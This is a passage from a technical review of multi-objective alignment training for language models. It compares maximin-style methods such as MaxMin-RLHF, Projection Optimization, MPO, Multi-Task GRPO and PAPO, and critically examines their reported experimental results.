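*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) comes much closer to maximin because it applies a p-norm to each objective's average reward minus the KL penalty. Developers choose p and a target level z, which define a target set of all non-negative vectors whose p-norm is at least z. In each round, the algorithm finds the point in this set nearest to the current averages and uses the direction towards it as the weights for the next run, so each run optimizes a weighted sum even though the overall rule is nonlinear.

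At p = −∞, the target is for every objective to reach z, and the weights are proportional to the shortfalls. If the averages are (1, 2, 5) and z is 3, the shortfalls are 2, 1 and 0, so the weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The algorithm in effect minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls. If z equals the maximin value V, it finds a maximin policy. If not, Xiong and Singh prove that an exact solution's lowest value is at least

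V − (√n + 1) · |V − z|.

Which option wins depends on the target z. Among (3, 5, 5), (3, 3, 9) and (2, 9, 9), a target of 3 leaves the first two tied, 3.5 selects (3, 5, 5) and 10 selects (2, 9, 9). Objectives above z get no weight, so once the lowest objectives reach z, the method doesn't go on to leximin's later comparisons.

In theory, the algorithm returns a mixture of the policies from all T rounds. The mixture's distance from the target exceeds the smallest possible distance by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T, plus an error from the limited number of comparisons. The version that Xiong and Singh tested is much cheaper. They first trained a separate LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion parameters for each objective. For exact policies with a KL penalty, the best policy for weights w_1 to w_n that add up to 1 has answer probabilities proportional to

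π_1(y|q)^(w_1) × … × π_n(y|q)^(w_n),

where π_i is the best policy for reward i alone. They could therefore try new weights by combining the models' outputs, without any more training. They used seven rounds, estimated the averages from 100 samples, and averaged the weights instead of mixing the policies, so the theorem doesn't directly cover this version.

The experiments tested five weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness and five of harmlessness and humour, all with p = 0.5. In nine of the ten cases, the projection method ended closer to its target than the same combination of models with fixed weights, although in two of those nine the difference was 0.003 or less. The experiments also compared the projection method with MaxMin-RLHF at p = −∞.

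| Objectives | Target | Projection method | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, humour | 1.5 | (1.097, 1.297) | (1.530, 1.146) |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.5 | (0.034, 0.497) | (−0.135, 0.393) |

The projection method and MaxMin-RLHF each do better on one pair of objectives in the table, although Xiong and Singh describe their results as stable and better. For harmlessness and humour, MaxMin-RLHF has the higher lowest value, 1.146 against 1.097. It also ends closer to the target, at a distance of 0.35 against 0.45, even though the projection method is designed to reduce that distance. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the projection method is better on both measures. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether either difference is more than noise.

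The method can also serve groups that combine the objectives differently. Each group then has its own target set, and the method aims for the region where all the sets overlap. In seven of ten tests with two groups, it came closer to that region than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF did.

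## What have experiments with language models shown?

MaxMin-RLHF, the comparison method in Xiong and Singh's tests, dates from 2024 and applies maximin to groups of annotators. Chakraborty and colleagues motivate it with a theorem about what a group loses when developers fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference between two penalised rewards, one from a policy trained for that group alone and one from the policy trained on the shared reward. For a group that supplies a share η of the data, the gap is at least a constant times

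d · (1 − η)/β²,

where d measures how far the group's preferences differ from everyone else's. With two groups, d is the distance between their choice probabilities. In the earlier example of an 80% majority and a 20% minority, d is 0.8. The bound is then four times as large for the minority as for the majority. (The proof sketch squares the mismatch between the rewards, which would make it 16 times as large, but the direction is the same.)

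Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It doesn't by itself favour maximin, because the gap is measured against the policy a group would choose for itself. When two groups want different things, any single policy, including the maximin one, leaves a gap for at least one of them.

### Finding the groups and training for the worst-off

MaxMin-RLHF doesn't need to know which group an annotator belongs to. It starts with one reward model per group and alternates between two steps.

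1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together.
2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it.

A few comparisons per person can be enough to tell which of two models better fits that person's choices. If one model gives each of ten choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.5, the whole set of choices is about 29 times as likely under the first model.

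Developers have to fix the number of groups in advance. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe how a reward model trained on fewer people fits their preferences more closely but has less data to learn from. They also consider giving each user or cluster a separate policy, which avoids a compromise between them.

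Once it has the reward models, MaxMin-RLHF measures each group's average reward, picks the group with the lowest average and makes one PPO update on that group's reward. It repeats these steps and returns the last policy. Each update therefore puts all the weight on the objective that is currently lowest, as in the GGF-PPO method that did worse than ERAM in the traffic tests. The published algorithm compares the average learned rewards without putting them on a common scale.

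### Two simulated groups

In the film-review test described earlier, which used the small model GPT-2, MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three datasets called P1, P2 and P3. Each dataset contains two groups of 40 users with different preferences, 30 for training and 10 for testing. GPT-4 simulated every user, following a written description of each group's taste. The clustering had assigned every user to the correct group by the fourth round.

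Chakraborty and colleagues first varied the mix of users in P1 and fitted a single reward model to each mix. With equal groups, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group had twice as many users, accuracy was 73% for the majority and 49% for the minority. At ten to one, it was 72% and 42%. The 42% is worse than random guessing, so the model had learned the majority's taste and applied it to everyone.

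They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table gives the win rates, as percentages, for the two groups in each dataset. The first group is the majority in the last row.

| Training | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 and 60.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 57.8 and 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 and 52.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 55.9 and 52.6 |
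| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1 and 45.1 | 54.0 and 46.0 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

Compared with the ten-to-one model, MaxMin-RLHF raises the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majority's. But this comparison changes the training data as well as the method. The clustering experiment drew equal numbers of users from each group, so its reward models had plenty of data on both, while the single reward model saw few comparisons from the minority. The row with equal groups is a fairer comparison, and there the lower of the two win rates rises by 5.5 points on P1, 0.8 on P2 and 2.9 on P3. If each of the 50 prompts gives one verdict, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of these gains is clearly distinguishable from noise on its own, although all three are positive.

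GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the test shows that the method can satisfy two tastes that GPT-4 can imitate and recognise. Real annotators may not fall into two distinct clusters, and the table doesn't show how well the clustering works when a minority supplies a tenth of the data.

### MaxMin-RLHF as a baseline

MaxMin-RLHF drew in Xiong and Singh's tests but did worse than *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) in a second comparison. *MPO* keeps the maximin goal but replaces reinforcement learning on the minimum with a step that needs less computation. It trains one specialist policy per objective and combines the specialists' answer probabilities in the same kind of weighted product that Xiong and Singh use. It searches for the weights by sampling answers from the reference model, so the specialists need no further training.

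MPO also chooses its own zero for each reward. From reward r_i it subtracts, for every prompt, the amount β log E exp(r_i/β), with the average taken over the reference model's answers. By the identity used earlier for the KL penalty, what remains of objective i's penalised score is

−β · KL(π ‖ π_i),

where π_i is the specialist for objective i. MPO therefore finds the policy whose largest KL divergence from any specialist is as small as possible. Every objective scores zero at its own specialist, which solves the problem of arbitrary zeros. But the rule now compares how much each objective loses relative to its specialist, and no longer how well each one is doing. An objective with a poor specialist can count as well served while its users are still unhappy.

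In a first test with film reviews and a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the weight on positive sentiment settled at 0.386, and the resulting policy had a better lowest score than any of six other weightings. A model trained on a single reward for the pooled data neglected sentiment. In an earlier version of the test by Chakraborty and colleagues, the single reward neglected brevity instead, so which objective is neglected seems to depend on how the data are set up.

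The main test used Qwen 2.5-7B and had three objectives. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared the answers with the original model's, and the win rates exclude ties. Reward Soups, the other baseline, combines the specialist models with equal weights.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups, β = 0.1 | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 |
| MaxMin-RLHF, β = 0.1 | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 |
| MPO, β = 0.1 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
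| Reward Soups, β = 0.5 | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF, β = 0.5 | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
| MPO, β = 0.5 | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 |

MaxMin-RLHF had the lowest minimum of the three methods at both settings, even though it trains to maximize the minimum and Reward Soups doesn't. At β = 0.1, every method made the model less helpful than it was before training.

The result is weak evidence about maximin as a rule, because MPO pursues maximin too. The methods also learned from different sources. MaxMin-RLHF used three ready-made reward models, rescaled by their means and standard deviations, while the MPO specialists were trained with DPO directly on comparisons. If the ready-made models measured helpfulness differently from the GPT judges, MaxMin-RLHF could have raised its lowest learned score and still come last. The judges' verdicts may also be noisy. At β = 0.1, MPO gave the humour specialist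 almost no weight, so its policy was close to a product of the other two specialists. Those two won 39.1% and 46.3% of comparisons on humour, yet MPO's policy won 54.1%.

### Weight collapse

Learned rewards complicate these tests, but programs can check the answers to some reasoning tasks. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained one model on several such tasks and tried to raise its accuracy on the task where it did worst. (Ramesh earlier led work on Group Robust Preference Optimization, a related method for groups with different preferences that needs no separate reward model.) In the first experiment, Qwen-2.5-3B learned three tasks: Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target; Zebra, a type of logic puzzle; and ARC, where it infers a rule from examples.

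They start from a constrained problem, which is to maximise the average score while no two tasks differ by more than an allowed gap G. The version they work with is

max over π, min over w: Σ_i w_i f_i(π) + (G/2) · Σ_i |w_i − 1/n|,

where the weights add up to 1 and the last term makes it costly to depart from equal weights. For a fixed policy, it pays to move weight from a task to the lowest one only if the two scores are more than G apart. Working out the minimum gives

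(1/n) · Σ_i min{f_i(π), σ_1(π) + G}.

This rule averages the task scores, but counts no score as more than G above the lowest. With G = 0 it is maximin, and with a large G it is the ordinary average. For example, with G = 0.3, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 count as 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3.

The training algorithm has to use the rewards themselves to find the worst task. GRPO's objective can be zero both when every answer to a prompt is wrong and when every answer is right, so its value can be the same for a failed task and a mastered one.

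Ramesh and colleagues first tried the strict rule, with G = 0. Almost all the weight went to whichever task was worst and stayed there until another task fell behind. After the early steps, the model got hardly any training on Countdown. At the end of the run, accuracy was low both on average and on the worst task. This could partly be expected from theory, since the guarantee for maximin training covers the mixture of policies from all rounds, not the last policy.

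Their remedy has two parts. The first changes the signal that sets the weights from f_i to

I_i + λ f_i,

where I_i is the latest improvement in task i's GRPO objective. Tasks with a low signal gain weight. A task that scores badly but is improving therefore gains less than one that scores equally badly and has stalled. A large λ brings the rule closer to strict maximin.

The second part is a sampler that aims to match each task's share of the useful examples to its weight. GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt if all the sampled answers earn the same reward, and ARC has many more such prompts than Zebra. In one run without the sampler, ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but supplied only about 45% of the useful examples. The sampler discards prompts that give no signal and draws more from the same task until each task has its intended share or the sampler reaches a limit on attempts.

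The next table separates the two parts. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that also discards useless prompts but doesn't control each task's share.

| Training on three tasks | Worst-task accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| GRPO with the sampler only, equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |

With both parts and λ = 0.25, worst-task accuracy reached 58.8%, 28.5 points higher than with GRPO. The sampler with equal weights achieved 24.3 points of that gain, and the adaptive weights added about 4. Most of the gain therefore came from the sampler, which repairs the training algorithm without favouring any task.

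The full method takes about 10% longer per step than DAPO but still scores higher for the same computing time. After 80 hours, the version with λ = 0.2 had reached 53.6% on the worst task and 60.6% on average, compared with 43.2% and 59.4% for DAPO.

Two larger tests gave similar results. With nine tasks (easy, medium and hard versions of three task families), worst-task accuracy was 46.3% at λ = 1.2, about 6 points higher than with DAPO and 16 points higher than with GRPO. Training on the three families one after another reached 41.1% at best, and the model partly forgot the earlier ones. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B and a mixture of mathematics, ARC, chemistry and physics, worst-task accuracy was 37.6% at λ = 0.2, 33.1% at λ = 0.05, 25.0% with DAPO and 15.0% with GRPO. In both tests, a larger λ raised worst-task accuracy but lowered average accuracy.

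Ramesh and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, pulling the weights back towards equality at every step. On three tasks, this matched the worst-task accuracy of the improvement signal and had a higher average. On nine tasks it did worse, and with a strong pull its worst-task accuracy was lower than DAPO's.

### A task that cannot improve

An old concern about maximin is that an objective the model can't learn could dominate the whole training run. The strict run shows how quickly the weight can collapse onto one objective, but it doesn't fully test this concern, because the model could learn all three tasks and the one it did worst on kept changing.

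Suppose instead that the scores are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and that no training can raise the first. Strict maximin then ranks all policies equally. An allowed gap G helps only if it is wide enough. With G = 0.3, the second and third scores both count as 0.3, so raising them still doesn't improve the objective. With G = 0.5, the second score can rise by another 0.1 before it reaches the cap.

The improvement signal doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives more weight to tasks that have stalled. A hopeless task has no improvement and the lowest score, so its signal is zero. At λ = 0.2, a task with a score of 0.4 has a signal of 0.08 plus its improvement, so it gradually loses weight unless it is getting worse quickly. A smaller λ slows this loss but doesn't reverse it.

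The training algorithm would limit the damage from a task the model never solves. Every answer would earn the same reward, so the sampler would discard the task's prompts and they wouldn't push the policy in a wrong direction. But the run would spend most of its time generating answers that don't contribute to training. In the nine-task experiment, a well-formatted wrong answer earned 0.1 points, so prompts whose answers differed only in formatting stayed in the batch. A task the model never solved could therefore train it to format its wrong answers.

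MPO's choice of zero point is more robust here. If no policy can change an objective's reward, that objective's specialist is the reference model itself. The objective then scores close to zero as long as the policy stays near the reference, no matter how low the raw reward is. It would still somewhat limit how far the policy moves from the reference, because the KL penalty lowers the objective's score.

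Developers can also run the freezing test from the saturation method on a suspect task, and exclude it from the minimum if its score doesn't change.

### Fixing the priority in advance

When developers know which objective matters most, they don't need the scores to tell them. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, propose a method called PAPO for a primary and an auxiliary reward. It works on the training signals that tell the algorithm whether to make an answer more or less likely. If the primary signal p and the auxiliary signal a have the same sign, PAPO uses p + κa, where κ sets the strength of the auxiliary reward. If they conflict, it uses

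p · [1 − tanh(κ|a|/|p|)].

The factor in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so the auxiliary signal can shrink the primary one but never reverse it. Suppose a wrong answer is short and has p = −0.5 and a = 2, with κ = 1. Adding the two signals gives +1.5, so training makes the answer more likely. PAPO gives about −0.0003, which barely discourages it. A final step centres the signals within the group, and a right answer still always ranks above a wrong one.

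This is a weaker promise than a fixed-priority rule over average scores, because PAPO only controls how the algorithm ranks answers during training.

Yuan and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B, with correctness as the primary reward and an 8,000-token limit as the auxiliary reward. Programs scored both. The figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Within the length limit |
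|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| PPO, plain sum | 43.6% | 76.9% |
| PPO with PAPO | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| GRPO, plain sum | 51.0% | 81.2% |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% |
| GRPO with PAPO | 59.9% | 87.6% |

Training on the plain sum made the model less accurate than before, much as in the earlier experiments with AMRP. PAPO improved both objectives, so it ranks above the plain-sum run with the same algorithm under the sum, maximin and a fixed priority for accuracy. Accuracy is the lower of the two scores in every row, so maximin would also have put its weight on accuracy. The table therefore supports PAPO as a training method but doesn't show which rule is best.

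In a test with software tools, PAPO with PPO raised accuracy from 86.3% to 88.9% but did somewhat worse on the auxiliary objective, with the average number of tool calls rising from 0.37 to 0.56 per question. Yuan and colleagues also trained models that handle images, with safety as the primary objective and helpfulness as the auxiliary one, and report that safety improved while helpfulness stayed strong. The choice of rule matters more here because maximin could give up some safety for helpfulness.

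### What the average lost

In theory, maximin cannot raise the average, because exactly maximizing the plain sum already gives the highest possible average. But in four of the six comparisons below, the maximin method has the higher average. Each cell lists the comparison method's number first and the maximin method's second.

| Comparison | Lowest value | Average |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF and single reward with equal groups, P1 | 52.0 → 57.5 | 54.0 → 58.8 |
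| The same, P2 | 53.7 → 54.5 | 53.9 → 55.3 |
| The same, P3 | 52.6 → 55.6 | 54.2 → 56.7 |
| MPO and Reward Soups, β = 0.1 | 44.8 → 46.3 | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| MPO and Reward Soups, β = 0.5 | 50.0 → 53.1 | 51.9 → 55.0 |
| Adaptive and equal weights under GRPO, three tasks | 30.3 → 41.9 | 52.0 → 43.9 |

When maximin has the higher average, the comparison method was not close to the best possible average on the judge's measure, either because it trained badly or because it was trained on something else. Developers can see from these rows which method worked better in practice, but not how much maximin lowers the average when both methods train well.

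The last row comes closest to measuring how much the other accuracies fall when the lowest one is raised, because only the weights differ. The lowest accuracy rose by 11.6 points and the other two together fell by about 36, a loss of roughly three points for each point gained. Harsanyi objected to maximin because it allows this kind of trade. But part of the loss came from the mismatch between weights and useful examples, and the sampler later removed that mismatch.

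None of these methods has a separate step for raising the second-lowest objective. At β = 0.1, MPO's sorted win rates are 46.3, 53.1 and 54.1, and those of Reward Soups are 44.8, 56.4 and 59.4. Leximin ranks MPO higher because its lowest win rate is 1.5 points higher, but MPO was not trained to raise the middle win rate once the lowest was settled. Multi-Task GRPO does protect the other tasks, but it does this by spreading the weight among them rather than by raising the lowest first and then the next lowest. For the two groups in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, leximin would take only one more run.
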